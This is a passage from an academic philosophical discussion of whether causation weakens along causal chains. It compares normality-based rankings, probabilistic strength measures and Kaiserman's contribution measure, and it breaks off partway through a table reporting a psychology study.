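Halpern and Hitchcock use a story about a ship to show that causation can weaken along a chain. Someone lights a match near a cask of rum, the rum ignites, and the ship burns. Lloyd's, which insured the ship, loses a lot of money, and a ruined insurance executive commits suicide. Each event after the match requires the event before it and one background condition.

| Event in the chain | Background condition it needs | Equation |
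|---|---|---|
| The match is lit (M) | | |
| The rum ignites (RI) | There is rum near the match (R) | RI = min(M, R) |
| The ship is destroyed (SD) | There is other fuel near the rum (F) | SD = min(RI, F) |
| Lloyd's suffers a loss (LL) | Lloyd's insured the ship (LI) | LL = min(SD, LI) |
| The executive commits suicide (ES) | The executive is unstable (EU) | ES = min(LL, EU) |

All nine variables are 1 in the story. The value 0 is typical for the match and the four background conditions, and the other four variables typically follow their equations. Without the match, nothing later in the chain happens, so M, RI, SD and LL each pass the but-for test for the suicide.

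A witness for the insurer's loss as a cause of the suicide must contain neither event, and restoring the loss must be enough to restore the suicide, so the executive has to remain unstable. But the match, the rum, the other fuel and the insurance policy affect the suicide only through the loss, and the 2005 definition permits setting all of them to 0. The best witness is therefore an uneventful voyage by a ship that Lloyd's didn't insure, in which the only unusual feature is the executive's instability.

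For the match, we can remove far fewer conditions. Without the rum, lighting the match would no longer lead to the suicide, so we must keep the rum, and likewise the other fuel, the insurance and the instability. Halpern and Hitchcock describe the witnesses for these two events, and the witnesses for the two events in between follow in the same way.

| Cause | What is still unusual in its best witness | Number of 1s |
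|---|---|---|
| Match (M) | Rum, other fuel, insurance, instability | 4 |
| Rum ignites (RI) | Other fuel, insurance, instability | 3 |
| Ship destroyed (SD) | Insurance, instability | 2 |
| Insurer's loss (LL) | Instability | 1 |

Nine variables actually have the value 1, so every witness is more normal than reality and all four events are causes. The match ranks lowest and the loss highest. This ordering holds even if some unusual features are more unusual than others, because each row's list is the list above it with one item removed.

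The ranking is only partial. The executive's instability is also a cause, but its witness has a stable executive and a ruined insurer, while the witness for the loss has an unstable executive and a solvent insurer. Each witness is more typical than the other in one respect, so the account by itself doesn't determine whether the loss or the instability was more of a cause.

### What happened in *Faulkner*

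Halpern and Hitchcock present the story as an Irish case, *Regina v. Faulkner* (1877). In their version, the executive's widow sued for compensation, and the court held that lighting the match was not legally a cause of the death. But the reported case was a criminal appeal about something else.

Robert Faulkner was a sailor on the *Zemindar*, which was carrying rum, sugar and cotton from Demerara to Liverpool. According to the University of Minnesota Law Library's *Regina v. Cunningham*, which summarises his case, he crept into the hold to steal rum, bored a hole in a cask and lit a match so he could see to plug it. The match set the flowing rum on fire. The Daily Telegraph's *A Ship Burned at Sea* reported in July 1876 that another ship rescued everyone on board and that Faulkner confessed to the second mate.

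The Crown charged Faulkner with the felony of setting fire to the ship, according to Quimbee's *Regina v. Faulkner*. The trial judge told the jury to convict if an act done during the theft caused the fire, even accidentally. Barry and Fitzgerald, in the judgments excerpted in Justia's *Regina v. Faulkner*, held that this instruction was wrong because the jury should have considered whether Faulkner acted maliciously. The court quashed the conviction.

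None of these accounts mentions a widow, Lloyd's or a suicide. There could have been a separate civil claim, but an appeal about malice would not have decided it. Halpern and Hitchcock cite only the criminal case for the suicide. Nobody in the appeal seems to have doubted that the match caused the fire. Fitzgerald did deny that a thief is criminally responsible for every result of the theft, however improbable or unforeseeable, but his point was about foreseeability and fault. So *Faulkner* isn't evidence that courts treat causation as weakening. The story still works as an invented example, because the calculation depends only on the story's equations and on what is typical.

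The real voyage does raise a doubt about what is typical. On a ship loaded with rum, sugar and cotton, there was nothing unusual about having rum in the hold or other fuel nearby. Insuring a merchant ship is hardly unusual either. Changing these assumptions changes the ranking:

| Unusual background conditions | M | RI | SD | LL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rum, other fuel, insurance, instability | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
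| Insurance, instability | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Instability only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each number is how many unusual features remain in that event's best witness. The chain has the same four links in every row. If only the executive's instability was unusual, the match is as much a cause of the suicide as the insurer's loss is.

### Unusual conditions, not links

Halpern and Hitchcock say that the weakening depends on how abnormal the circumstances must be for the chain to run from start to finish, not simply on distance or the number of links. Their account therefore supports Moore's conclusion about some chains, but not his explanation of it.

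Under this grading, causation doesn't weaken along the line of dominoes, but it can weaken along the chain from the remark to the bankruptcy. Each domino needs a level table and a neighbour within reach, which are normal for a line of dominoes, so the first is as much a cause of the last fall as the third is. The remark led to bankruptcy only because a manager was already close to resigning and the company couldn't survive without the manager. If both conditions were unusual, the remark and the quarrel each needed both of them, while the resignation needed only the second. The remark and the quarrel therefore rank equally as causes, below the resignation.

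Grading causes by normality avoids Beebee's objection that events can't be counted. Dividing the ship's destruction into ten smaller events doesn't change the grades, as long as none of them needs a further unusual condition. But the grades still depend on what the modeller includes. In a model that leaves out the rum, the match and the burning rum have equally normal witnesses, so one step of the weakening disappears.

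The mechanism is closer to dilution than to a loss at each link, since an early event counts for less only when other factors join the chain. Unlike dilution, though, it depends on how unusual those factors are rather than how much they contribute. This lets Halpern and Hitchcock handle the countless background conditions of every event, which are a problem for dilution. Gravity contributes to each domino's fall, but because it is always there, it doesn't lower the rank of anything before it.

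Halpern and Hitchcock extend the method to intervening causes, which Moore hoped to replace by counting events. Suppose Anne negligently spills petrol and Bob throws a cigarette into it, either maliciously or because he carelessly fails to notice the petrol. They treat Bob's carelessness as less abnormal than Anne's negligence, and his malice as more abnormal, following the law's scale of guilt.

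| Bob's state of mind | Still abnormal in Anne's witness | Still abnormal in Bob's witness | Greater cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | Bob's carelessness | Anne's negligence | Anne |
| Malicious | Bob's malice | Anne's negligence | Bob |

The number of events between the spill and the fire is the same in both rows, so counting them can't explain this change. But the account doesn't quite match the legal doctrine. Lawyers say malice breaks the chain, so Anne is not a cause at all, while in this account she is still a cause but ranks lower.

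The ordering is also less useful when the abnormalities are of different kinds. In Moore's example of the prison wall, lightning relights a fuse that a man lit to free some inmates. Lighting the fuse was a crime, and the lightning strike was improbable. Without some way to weigh one kind of abnormality against the other, the ordering doesn't rank the two causes.

### When earlier events have to stay as they were

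The calculation for the ship relies on changing other variables in a way that the modified (2015) version of the Halpern–Pearl definition doesn't allow. Under the 2005 version, the witness for the insurer's loss also removes the match, the rum, the other fuel and the insurance. Under the modified version, as Halpern explains, other variables can only be frozen at their actual values. Removing the loss by an intervention changes nothing earlier, so the match is still lit and the insured ship still burns, but Lloyd's somehow loses nothing.

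Suppose 0 is the typical value of every variable, including those that depend on others. The witnesses under the modified definition are then as follows.

| Cause | Variables that are still 1 | Number | Number under the 2005 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | R, F, LI, EU | 4 | 4 |
| RI | M, R, F, LI, EU | 5 | 3 |
| SD | M, R, RI, F, LI, EU | 6 | 2 |
| LL | M, R, RI, F, SD, LI, EU | 7 | 1 |

The order has reversed. Freezing more variables can't make a witness more normal, because their actual values are all 1. Each list contains the one above it, so the match has the most normal witness and is the greatest cause of the suicide, while the loss, which comes just before the suicide, is the least.

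The result is even stranger if we follow Halpern and Hitchcock's assumption that dependent variables typically obey their equations. The assumption makes no difference under the 2005 version, where none of the best witnesses violates an equation. Under the modified definition, the witness for the loss violates one, because in it the ship is insured and destroyed but there is no loss. This witness has every unusual starting condition that reality had, plus the violated equation, so it is less normal than what happened and fails the rule about witnesses. The witnesses for the ship's destruction and the burning rum fail for the same reason. The match would then be the only event in the chain that caused the suicide, which is very hard to believe.

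Even without unusual background conditions, lengthening the chain makes the problem worse. In a line of dominoes, removing the fall of the tenth leaves nine fallen dominoes in the witness, while removing the fall of the first leaves none. If each domino typically stands, the witness for the first fall is the more normal one. The ranking then depends on position in the line, as Moore would like, but it makes the first fall a stronger cause of the final outcome than the tenth, when his account requires it to be weaker.

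So the weakening depends on which version of the Halpern–Pearl definition we add normality to. The result for Anne and Bob doesn't have this problem, because each of its witnesses changes a single starting condition and lets the rest follow.

This matters because researchers still use the modified definition. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) adopts it, and in *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025), Halpern and Pass call it the simplest version to state. Someone who wants the ship's ranking could keep the 2005 version or use normality differently. Halpern's book *Actual Causality* (2016) returns to causal chains and includes an alternative approach to normality. In *Review of Joseph Halpern, Actual Causality* (2018), Rosenberg and Glymour complain more generally that the book's normality conditions make it harder for the basic theory to give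 plausible results in several cases.

Another possibility is to let earlier events change when we imagine a later one away, which philosophers call backtracking. If we ask what would have happened had Lloyd's lost nothing, it is natural to think that the ship would have arrived safely. Halpern and Pass restate the definition so that it works with theories that permit this. On their version, A is a cause of B if both are true and there is some further truth C such that, if A had been false and C still true, B would have been false. (A must also contain nothing superfluous.)

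Their definition doesn't rank causes, but we can add the ranking. Suppose the smallest change that would have prevented the loss is that nobody lit the match. The witness for the loss is then the same as the witness for the match, with the rum, the other fuel, the insurance and the instability all in place. The burning rum and the destruction of the ship can share that witness too, so every event in the chain ranks equally as a cause. This modest backtracking removes the reversal but doesn't restore the weakening. To restore it, we would have to imagine the rum and the insurance gone as well, which makes the world more normal than preventing the loss requires.

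That may be what people do. Someone who thinks about an insurer that lost nothing probably pictures an ordinary voyage, not a voyage that went wrong in every way except one. If so, the 2005 version, by allowing this freedom, fairly describes how people judge causes, whatever its other faults. But a ranking justified this way is about what people find natural to imagine.

### Whose norms?

Moore wants liability to depend on a relation that exists whatever anyone thinks, and normality seems a poor basis for one. Halpern and Hitchcock anticipate this objection, listing the worries that norms would make causation subjective, socially constructed, value-laden, context-dependent and vague. They largely accept that their account has these features, but reply that the equations are objective. Whether the ship would have burned without the match is a fact about the world. Saying that the match caused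 the suicide is a judgement made afterwards, usually to decide who or what was responsible, and norms can reasonably affect a judgement with that purpose. They also think people can argue rationally about which defaults are appropriate.

Moore could accept the reply only by giving up his main thesis. He uses the degree of causation to help determine how responsible someone is. If an act is more of a cause partly because it was wrong, its wrongness has already affected the degree, and a judge who then adds the defendant's fault would count the wrongness twice. Halpern and Hitchcock note a related limit on their own method, which can't include a norm such as "don't cause problems" in the ordering because we can't tell whether someone broke it until we know what caused the problem.

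Excluding normal events altogether also has a drawback. Suppose a sailor lights a lamp in the hold every evening, as his duties require. One evening a cask has leaked, and the lamp ignites the rum. An evening with the leak but without the lamp would have been less normal than what happened, so lighting the lamp doesn't count as a cause of the fire to any degree. This is a strange conclusion for anyone who thinks of causation as a physical relation, because the flame ignited the rum just as Faulkner's match did. An anonymous referee raised a worry of this sort about typical events. Halpern and Hitchcock answer that the equations already list everything the fire depended on, and that judgements of actual causation are useful because they are selective.

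They suggest that philosophers who want to keep human norms out could take a system's state at some starting time as its default, so that only changes are abnormal. This fits Moore's view that causes are events and that events are changes, not standing states.

But this objective way of choosing defaults doesn't produce the weakening Moore describes along the ship's chain. Just before the match was lit, the rum, the other fuel, the insurance policy and the executive's instability were all in place. If that state is the default, lighting the match is the only abnormal starting condition. Under the 2005 version, all four events in the chain then share one perfectly normal witness, in which nobody lights the match and nothing follows. They therefore tie, as in the last row of the table of background conditions, and the ranking that Halpern and Hitchcock offered as support for Moore disappears.

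Even where the ranking survives, it provides neither the amounts nor the comparisons between separate cases that Beebee thinks the law needs.

### Sensitive and unstable causes

*Graded Causation and Defaults* connects the ship to David Lewis's idea of "sensitive" causation. In Lewis's example, he writes a strong letter of recommendation for a job candidate, who gets the post. The runner-up takes a job elsewhere and displaces a third candidate, who goes to another university, meets a spouse there and has a child. The child eventually dies. Lewis counts writing the letter as a cause of the death, but calls the causation sensitive because it depended on a complicated set of circumstances that could easily have been different.

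The philosopher James Woodward calls such causes unstable, because the letter would not have led to the death in the same way if things had been slightly different. The child might never have been born, or the death might have occurred without depending on the letter, for example if the third candidate would have moved to the same university anyway. Woodward argues that stability often affects people's judgements about causes.

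Lewis thinks sensitivity explains why we hesitate to call the letter a cause. His theory is all-or-nothing, so sensitivity doesn't make the letter a lesser cause. Halpern and Hitchcock build something similar into their definition of actual causation itself, which they say lets us take stability into account.

It does so only in part, because a circumstance can be fragile without being abnormal. It is normal for a committee to rank one good candidate above another, or for two people to meet at a university. Suppose the letter's effect depended on ten such circumstances, all of them normal. Very small changes could have prevented at least one of them, so the letter is an unstable cause of the death. But no unusual condition was involved, so the normality ranking places the letter no lower than the events that came after it.

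A cause can also be fairly stable but rank lower because it depends on something abnormal. In the case of the chipped milk bottle, the woman died from a cut on her hand because she had a rare blood condition. That condition was abnormal, so the cut ranks below developing blood poisoning as a cause of her death. But she would have had the condition whenever she was cut, so given her illness, she might well have died even if she had cut another finger or picked up the bottle an hour later.

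Stability may therefore suit Moore better than normality. Facts about the world, rather than anyone's rules, determine whether the death would still have depended on the letter in slightly different circumstances. Deciding which differences are slight still takes some judgement, much as Lewis's theory depends on how similar other possible situations are to the actual one. Long chains will also often be less stable than short ones, since they usually depend on more circumstances that might have been different.

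A distant cause need not be less stable than a near one. If fifty dominoes are well spaced, the last one falls whether the first push is a little harder or softer, a second earlier or later, so the push is a very stable cause of the last fall. A single careless word can be a very unstable cause of the quarrel that follows a moment later.

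## Probability and causal contribution along a chain

A careless word may start a quarrel that leads to a resignation, but neither step is certain. When links are unreliable like this, the first event changes the probability of the last event less than it changes the probability of the next one. This is the clearest sense in which causal influence weakens along a chain, and we can calculate by how much.

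The calculation uses a measure that Sprenger defends in *Foundations of a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength* (2017). The strength of a cause is the probability of the effect when we make the cause happen, minus the effect's probability when we prevent the cause. If 70 per cent of patients recover with a drug and 40 per cent recover without it, the drug has a strength of 0.3 as a cause of recovery. A strength of 1 means the effect is certain with the cause and impossible without it. A negative strength means the cause makes the effect less likely.

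As in structural-equation models, "make happen" and "prevent" refer to interventions. A barometer's reading therefore has a strength of 0 as a cause of the air pressure.

### Multiplying the links

Suppose A affects C only through B. Let a₁ be the probability of B if A happens and a₀ its probability if A doesn't. Let b₁ and b₀ be the probabilities of C with and without B.

If A happens, C can come about in two ways. Either B happens and C follows, or B doesn't happen and C occurs anyway. The probability of C given A is therefore:

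a₁b₁ + (1 − a₁)b₀ = b₀ + a₁(b₁ − b₀)

By the same reasoning, the probability of C without A is b₀ + a₀(b₁ − b₀). Subtracting the second from the first gives:

(a₁ − a₀)(b₁ − b₀)

The strength of A as a cause of C is the strength of A as a cause of B multiplied by the strength of B as a cause of C. We can repeat the step for each further link, so the strength of a whole chain is the product of the strengths of its links. The derivation assumes that once we know whether B happened, learning whether A happened doesn't change the probability of C.

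Suppose each event raises the probability of the next from 0.1 to 0.9, so that every link has a strength of 0.8.

| Links | Probability of the last event if the first happens | Probability if the first is prevented | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.11 |

After ten links, the last event is almost as likely without the first as with it. But if each event is certain to follow the one before it and can't happen without it, every link has a strength of 1, and so does the whole chain, however long it is. A chain weakens because its links are uncertain, not because there are many of them. Two links of strength 0.3 make a weaker chain (0.09) than ten links of strength 0.8 (about 0.11).

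This measure avoids Beebee's objection that nobody can count the events in a chain. If we divide a link of strength 0.8 into two equal links, each must have a strength of about 0.89, and their product is still 0.8. The measure also provides amounts that courts could compare across cases, which Beebee thought the law needed and Moore's event count couldn't supply.

The probability account fits some of those cases well. Speeding early in a streetcar's journey hardly changes the chance that a tree will hit it, so the speeding is a very weak cause of the injury, however few events come between them. Posting poisoned candy is a strong cause of a death on the other side of the country, because the post is fairly reliable and people tend to eat candy that arrives. The chipped milk bottle is a problem for the account, because leaving one on a doorstep raises the chance of a death only very slightly,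 yet the court held the vendor liable.

Goh proposes that a chain of two links is only as strong as its weaker link. Extended to ten links of strength 0.8, this rule gives the first event a strength of 0.8, instead of the 0.11 that multiplication gives. Sprenger accepts that multiplication may not be the only reasonable way to combine links, but considers it the simplest. Sprenger also proves that, among measures comparing the effect's probability with and without the cause, only the difference between the two probabilities, or a measure that ranks causes in the same order, multiplies along a chain.

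Sprenger's argument for the measure does not rely on the fact that it multiplies, so citing the measure as evidence that influence multiplies is not circular. Suppose a teacher sets more assignments, and students can pass with honours, pass without honours, or fail. The assignments should count as a stronger cause of passing in general than of passing with honours only if they also make passing without honours more likely. Sprenger shows that a measure meeting this kind of condition has to use a difference between probabilities, and the product rule follows from that by arithmetic.

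### Other measures of strength

Fitelson and Hitchcock (2011), in *Probabilistic Measures of Causal Strength*, survey several ways of turning these probabilities into a number. Three of the alternatives that Sprenger discusses behave differently along a chain:

- **The ratio measure**, which comes from David Lewis, divides the effect's probability with the cause by its probability without it. Sprenger rescales it to run from −1 to 1 by dividing the difference between the two probabilities by their sum.
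- **Cheng's measure**, from the psychologist Patricia Cheng, divides the difference by the probability that the effect would be absent without the cause. The statistician I. J. Good proposed a measure in 1961 that ranks causes in the same order.
- **The bare probability** is how likely the effect is given the cause, ignoring how likely it would have been otherwise.

The table applies them to four chains of ten links.

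| How each event depends on the one before | Difference | Ratio (rescaled) | Cheng | Bare probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows with probability 0.9, never happens without it | 0.35 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Always follows, has a 0.1 chance without it | 0.35 | 0.21 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability rises from 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Always follows, never happens without it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

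In the first chain, the last event still can't happen without the first, so the ratio measure stays at its maximum. In the second chain, the first event still guarantees the last, so Cheng's measure stays at its maximum. A chain with uncertain links can therefore weaken on one measure and not on another, while a chain whose links are all certain doesn't weaken on any of them.

The bare probability of an effect given its supposed cause can even rise with distance along the chain. Suppose A gives B a 50 per cent chance of happening, and C has a 90 per cent chance whether or not B happens. By this measure, A scores 0.5 as a cause of B and 0.9 as a cause of C, although it makes no difference to C.

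Sprenger objects to the ratio measure mainly because its value stays the same when something irrelevant is added to the effect. If a painkiller doubles the chance that a headache goes away, it also doubles the chance that the headache goes away and the patient's cholesterol happens to fall. A doctor relying on the ratio might therefore think the painkiller treats cholesterol. The difference measure gives the combined effect a lower score than relief of the headache alone.

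### Tendencies and actual chains

All of these numbers measure how much one event tends to bring about another. Moore's question is about a chain of events that has already occurred, which is a serious objection to using tendencies to answer it.

De Craecker, in *Actual Causation*, connects Good's work with Moore's claim through a game. An urn holds a red ball on the left and a black ball on the right. Someone shakes the urn four times, and each shake has a one in four chance of swapping the balls. The player wins if the red ball ends up on the left. Each shake is a link of strength 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2, so the red ball's starting position has a strength of (1/2)⁴ = 1/16 as a cause of winning. More shakes would weaken it further. If a coin toss decided even one of the swaps, the strength would drop to zero. De Craecker compares these two effects to the gradual weakening and the sudden break in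 the chain that Moore discusses in connection with proximate cause.

But suppose the first two shakes swap the balls, the other two don't, and the player wins. If the red ball had started on the right and the shakes had gone the same way, the player would have lost, so this win depended completely on where the ball started. The same is true if a coin toss decided one of the swaps, even though the starting position then didn't make a win more likely. De Craecker still calls the starting position a weak cause, because we have no control over the processes in between. That lack of control seems a better reason to bet cautiously than to think the starting position contributed little to this win.

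An event can cause an effect that it made less likely. In *Probabilistic Causality*, Salmon discusses Deborah Rosen's example of a golf ball that hits a branch and bounces straight into the hole. Hitting a branch usually makes a good score less likely, but here it was essential. One could reply that the exact angle and speed of the collision made the ball likely to go in. Salmon finds this reply artificial and doubts it would work for every such example.

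Backups cause the opposite problem. In one of Sprenger's examples, which resembles the trainee assassin case, poison kills a king, but the poison's causal strength is close to zero because a backup assassin would almost certainly have shot him otherwise. Sprenger presents the measure as a guide to what interventions would achieve and leaves open whether it also applies to actual causation.

The source of the uncertainty is also unclear. If we knew the weight and spacing of every domino, we might be certain which ones would fall, and each link would then have a strength of 1 or 0. Salmon considers it a declaration of faith to believe that enough detail would always remove the uncertainty. But if the probabilities reflect only what we don't know, so does the weakening, and it can't be the mind-independent quantity that Moore wants.

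### How likely it is that the first event was a cause

A court usually asks whether the defendant's act caused the harm in a particular case. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (Dawid, Humphreys and Musio, 2019) shows how different this is from asking whether such acts tend to cause such harm. Suppose a medicine raises the proportion of healthy children from one third to two thirds, so its strength, the difference between the two proportions, is 1/3. Ann took the medicine and is healthy. We can't tell from its strength alone whether the medicine made her healthy.

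If the treatment helps one child in three and does nothing for the rest, half of the healthy children who took it would have been healthy anyway, so the probability that it helped Ann is 1/2. But it might help two children in three and make the third ill. In that case it certainly helped Ann, because every child who is healthy with it would have been ill without it. Both possibilities produce the same trial results, so the trial shows only that the probability is between 1/2 and 1.

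For a single chain in which we have observed every event, Dawid and colleagues prove another product rule. The probability that the first event caused the last is the product of the probabilities that each event caused the next. In their example, 121 dominoes stand in a row, and the fall of each raises the chance that the next will fall from 0.005 to 0.995. Each link has a strength of 0.99, so over 120 links the strength is about 0.30. The probability that the first fall caused the last depends on what an investigator finds:

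| What the investigator knows | Lowest possible probability that the first fall caused the last |
|---|---|
| The first and last dominoes fell | 0.46 |
| The middle one fell too | Just over 0.50 |
| Every domino fell | 0.55 |

Dawid and colleagues suppose that a figure above 0.5 is enough to convict the first domino, so the investigator should check the middle of the row. The last figure follows from their formula. It is low even though every domino is known to have fallen, because any of them might have fallen without being pushed by its neighbour. Dawid and colleagues explain that each extra step is another point at which the chain might have broken.

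These are probabilities that the first fall was a cause, not amounts of causation. In the model, the first event affects the last if and only if every event affects the next. The boulder and the dog bite don't contradict this, because the model has only one route and each event either happens or doesn't. If we learned that each domino had knocked over the next, the probability would be 1, whether the row had 121 dominoes or a million.

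People may also be reluctant to blame someone for a remote harm because they are unsure whether that person's act caused it. The longer the chain, the more likely it is that some link failed and the harm came about in another way. A judge who is unsure whether an act was a cause may describe it as a weak cause.

Observing more of the same process has the opposite effect. If Ann's recovery went through many similar steps and we confirmed every one, the lowest possible probability that the medicine helped her would rise from 0.5 to about 0.58. We would have listed more events between the medicine and her recovery, yet have slightly more reason to think the medicine caused the recovery.

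### Kaiserman's measure of contribution

One way to take account of what actually happened is to identify the causes first and use probabilities only to compare them. Kaiserman (2016) does this in *Cause and Context*. On this account, several events jointly cause an effect if together they were enough for it in the circumstances and none of them was superfluous. Causing is all-or-nothing, but each event can contribute more or less to the effect, depending on how close it came to being enough by itself.

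Beebee and Kaiserman (2020), in *Causal Contribution in War*, illustrate this with a car crash that a driver's drunkenness and a rainstorm caused together. Suppose the crash had a probability of 0.9 given the drunkenness and 0.2 given the rain. An event's contribution is its own figure divided by the total for all the events that caused the effect together:

- Drunkenness: 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) = 0.82
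- Rain: 0.2 / (0.9 + 0.2) = 0.18

Kaiserman also gives the example of a committee whose chair has two votes and whose three other members have one each. They all vote against replacing some old equipment, which later injures a worker. No single member's vote made a difference, but the chair seems to have contributed more. The chair and any one other member are enough for a majority. If each member was equally likely to vote either way, the chance of a majority against replacement was 7/8 given the chair's vote and 5/8 given the other member's. The formula therefore puts the chair's contribution to the decision at 7/12 and the other member's at 5/12.

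The golf ball case is less of a problem on this approach. Contributions can't be negative, so the collision with the branch can count as a small one even though it made success less likely.

In a chain where each event is sure to lead to the next and no other factors join, each earlier event is enough by itself for the last one. Each therefore has a contribution of 1, however long the chain is. The result is more complicated if other factors join the chain.

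Moore multiplies contributions in such cases. In a 2013 reply that Beebee and Kaiserman quote, he says that the number of events is only a proxy, and that a cause's share usually falls because other causes join at each stage. If dryness was 20 per cent of the cause of a match's lighting, and the later stages had shares of 40, 40 and 50 per cent, the dryness was 1.6 per cent of the cause of the explosion. Moore's earlier work describes the same dilution without percentages. Beebee and Kaiserman think this may be correct, but note that Moore doesn't say where the percentages come from.

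Their own formula can give different results. Suppose each link in a chain A, B, C, D needs one independent condition. Suppose also that A and the three conditions each had an even chance of occurring, and that all of them occurred.

| Cause of D | Equal shares multiplied, as in Moore's example | Kaiserman's formula |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| B | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| C | 1/2 | 4/5 |
| The condition at the last link | 1/2 | 1/4 at most |

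Given A, D still needs three conditions, so its probability is 1/8. Its probability is also 1/8 given any one of the conditions, so A and the three conditions contribute 1/4 each. Given B, D's probability is 1/4. Given either of the two remaining conditions, it is only 1/8, so B contributes 1/2. Contributions therefore get smaller further back in this chain, but being close to the effect doesn't make a contribution large, since the last condition acts immediately before D and contributes no more than A does.

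A's contribution also depends on what we count as a cause. If we treat the three conditions as part of the background, as we usually treat oxygen when explaining a fire, A alone was enough for D, and its contribution rises from 1/4 to 1. Beebee and Kaiserman call the choice of background conditions a difficult question and don't try to settle it.

### Two bombs

Beebee and Kaiserman test the measure against Moore's event count with two cases. In the first, a man plants a bomb under a victim's house and lights a slow-burning fuse. The bomb goes off days later and kills the victim. In the second, the fuse soon goes out because most of it is flame-resistant, but seconds later lightning strikes the bomb and sets it off.

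The man seems to contribute less in the second case, although the death follows sooner. As with the relit fuse at the prison wall, the number of events doesn't easily explain this. Beebee and Kaiserman argue that he contributes less because lighting the faulty fuse didn't make the death very likely, whereas lighting the slow one did. They conclude that an act's contribution need not depend on how much time or how many events separate it from the harm.

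The formula gives an odd result in the second case, though. The death needed both the bomb and the lightning, so its probability given the bomb was the chance of lightning striking there, and its probability given the lightning was the chance of the man planting a bomb. Suppose the chance of lightning was one in a million. If the chance of the man planting a bomb was one in a thousand, he contributed about 0.001. If he was so peaceful that it was also one in a million, he contributed 1/2. A habitual bomber would then contribute less to the death than someone who did the same thing out of character. Unusual events count for more here, as they do in the normality rankings, and it is hard to see why a habit of bombing should reduce the bomber's share.

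A court could decide which causes are proximate by requiring a contribution above some threshold. The slow fuse would meet it, and the faulty fuse probably wouldn't. Kaiserman offers a causal theory of proximate causation but defends a proportional rule of liability, which has less need of a threshold because someone who contributed very little would owe very little.

### Voters, screws and munitions trucks

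Beebee and Kaiserman apply the measure to the dispute about whether civilians who contribute to an unjust war are legitimate targets. Civilians may vote for the war, write propaganda or make weapons, but Jeff McMahan, Seth Lazar and Cécile Fabre, among others, think most of them contribute too little, or too remotely, to lose their right not to be attacked.

On Beebee and Kaiserman's account, a contribution isn't small merely because it is remote. Fabre thinks that tightening screws on a tank engine contributes too little to make someone a target, whereas driving a truckload of munitions to the army might contribute enough. Beebee and Kaiserman argue that either could contribute a little or a lot:

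| Act | Small contribution | Large contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Tightening a screw | Many people could do it, and others check the screw repeatedly | Only one specialist could do it, and noticed the vital loose screw by chance |
| Driving munitions | Many drivers are available and face severe penalties if the load doesn't arrive | The only driver goes out of the way to deliver it, against the odds |

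The act is the same in each row, but its share is smaller when replacements are available, because the other causes then come close to being enough without it. The formula therefore takes some account of how necessary an act was, even though it starts from how close the act came to being sufficient.

Similarly, if a whole cabinet votes for war, no single minister's vote decides the result, but a minister whose vote makes the others more likely to agree contributes more than they do. If a referendum needed a million equally influential votes to approve a war, each of those votes would contribute a millionth to the decision. That share is tiny because so many people voted, and it would be the same however soon the fighting began.

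Beebee and Kaiserman conclude that degrees of contribution don't neatly separate soldiers from civilians, or even people who tighten screws from people who drive trucks. Lazar had argued that no threshold of responsibility would expose most soldiers to attack while protecting most civilians. Beebee and Kaiserman think some threshold could leave substantial numbers of people on each side, but the two groups probably wouldn't be soldiers and civilians. They also admit that nobody in a war is likely to know enough to calculate these contributions.

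Beebee later co-wrote, with Baron and colleagues, the 2025 paper that argues against degrees of causation. Her view changed only in part, because the earlier paper already denied that causing has degrees, took no position on whether contributions affect liability, and allowed that there might be several legitimate measures of contribution. But it defended a particular number for how much an act contributed, and the later paper suggests that we can do without such numbers. On the later view, we can say that the truck driver was a cause of the threat, and then ask directly how easily the army could have found another driver.

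## How people judge distant causes

Moore appeals to common sense about Caesar, and Beebee replies with the example of colonisation, but both rely on their own sense of what sounds natural. Psychologists have put such questions to larger numbers of people, usually by describing a short series of events and asking how much each person or event caused the outcome.

If ordinary judgement supports Moore, people should rate an event as less of a cause when the chain between it and the effect is longer, and they should do so because of the length itself. But longer chains also often make an outcome less likely or harder to foresee, and they give other people more chances to do something wrong. Any of these could explain a lower rating.

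### Weak causes and unsure answers

The main evidence on whether in-between ratings express doubt or a belief in weak causes comes from *Confidence and gradation in causal judgment* (O'Neill and colleagues, 2022). O'Neill and colleagues first reanalysed four earlier studies in which people could choose any point on a continuous scale. Most answers were all-or-nothing, but some fell in between. In a new experiment, people gave more in-between answers when they were less confident, a result that Baron and colleagues cite against degrees of causation.

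Illari and colleagues rely on a second experiment from the same research, in which businesses dumped waste and caused contamination. The number of businesses varied, as did whether one business's waste was enough to cause the contamination. When there were more businesses, participants rated each as less of a cause but were just as confident in their answers.

Some people who give in-between answers seem to be unsure, while others seem to believe the cause was weak, though the two are hard to separate completely. *Measuring and Modeling Confidence in Human Causal Judgment* (O'Neill, Henne and colleagues, 2021), a study with 3,020 participants, found that how normal an event is also affects people's confidence in their causal judgements.

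This is evidence that people grade causes, but the ratings fell because other causes were present, which is dilution. Illari and colleagues describe a similar result for cooking contests in which a team needs only one high score to succeed. When three members score highly, people rate each as less of a cause of the team's success than they would if only one had. Neither experiment varied the length of a causal chain.

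Illari and colleagues also cite a 1997 study by Spellman, in which participants knew all the probabilities and gave higher ratings to events that contributed more to the probability of the outcome. Rating events this way doesn't favour later ones just because they are later. Suppose a team's chance of winning rises from 0.1 to 0.8 with its first goal and from 0.8 to 1 with its second. If people credit each goal with the increase it brought, the first gets 0.7 and the second 0.2.

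### Giving the order and carrying it out

Cheung, Qiao and colleagues (2026) tested people's judgments about causal chains directly in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain*. In one story, Adam tells Ben to attack Veronica, Ben attacks her, and she dies of her injuries. Participants in the United Kingdom rated from 0 to 100 how much each man was the cause of her death. Some participants in the second and fourth studies read a longer version, in which Veronica survives with a damaged leg and later dies in a fall caused by the injury. Those two studies also used other stories with the same structure.

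| Study | Participants | What varied | Result for ratings of cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | Nothing | Ben's share 58, Adam's share 42 |
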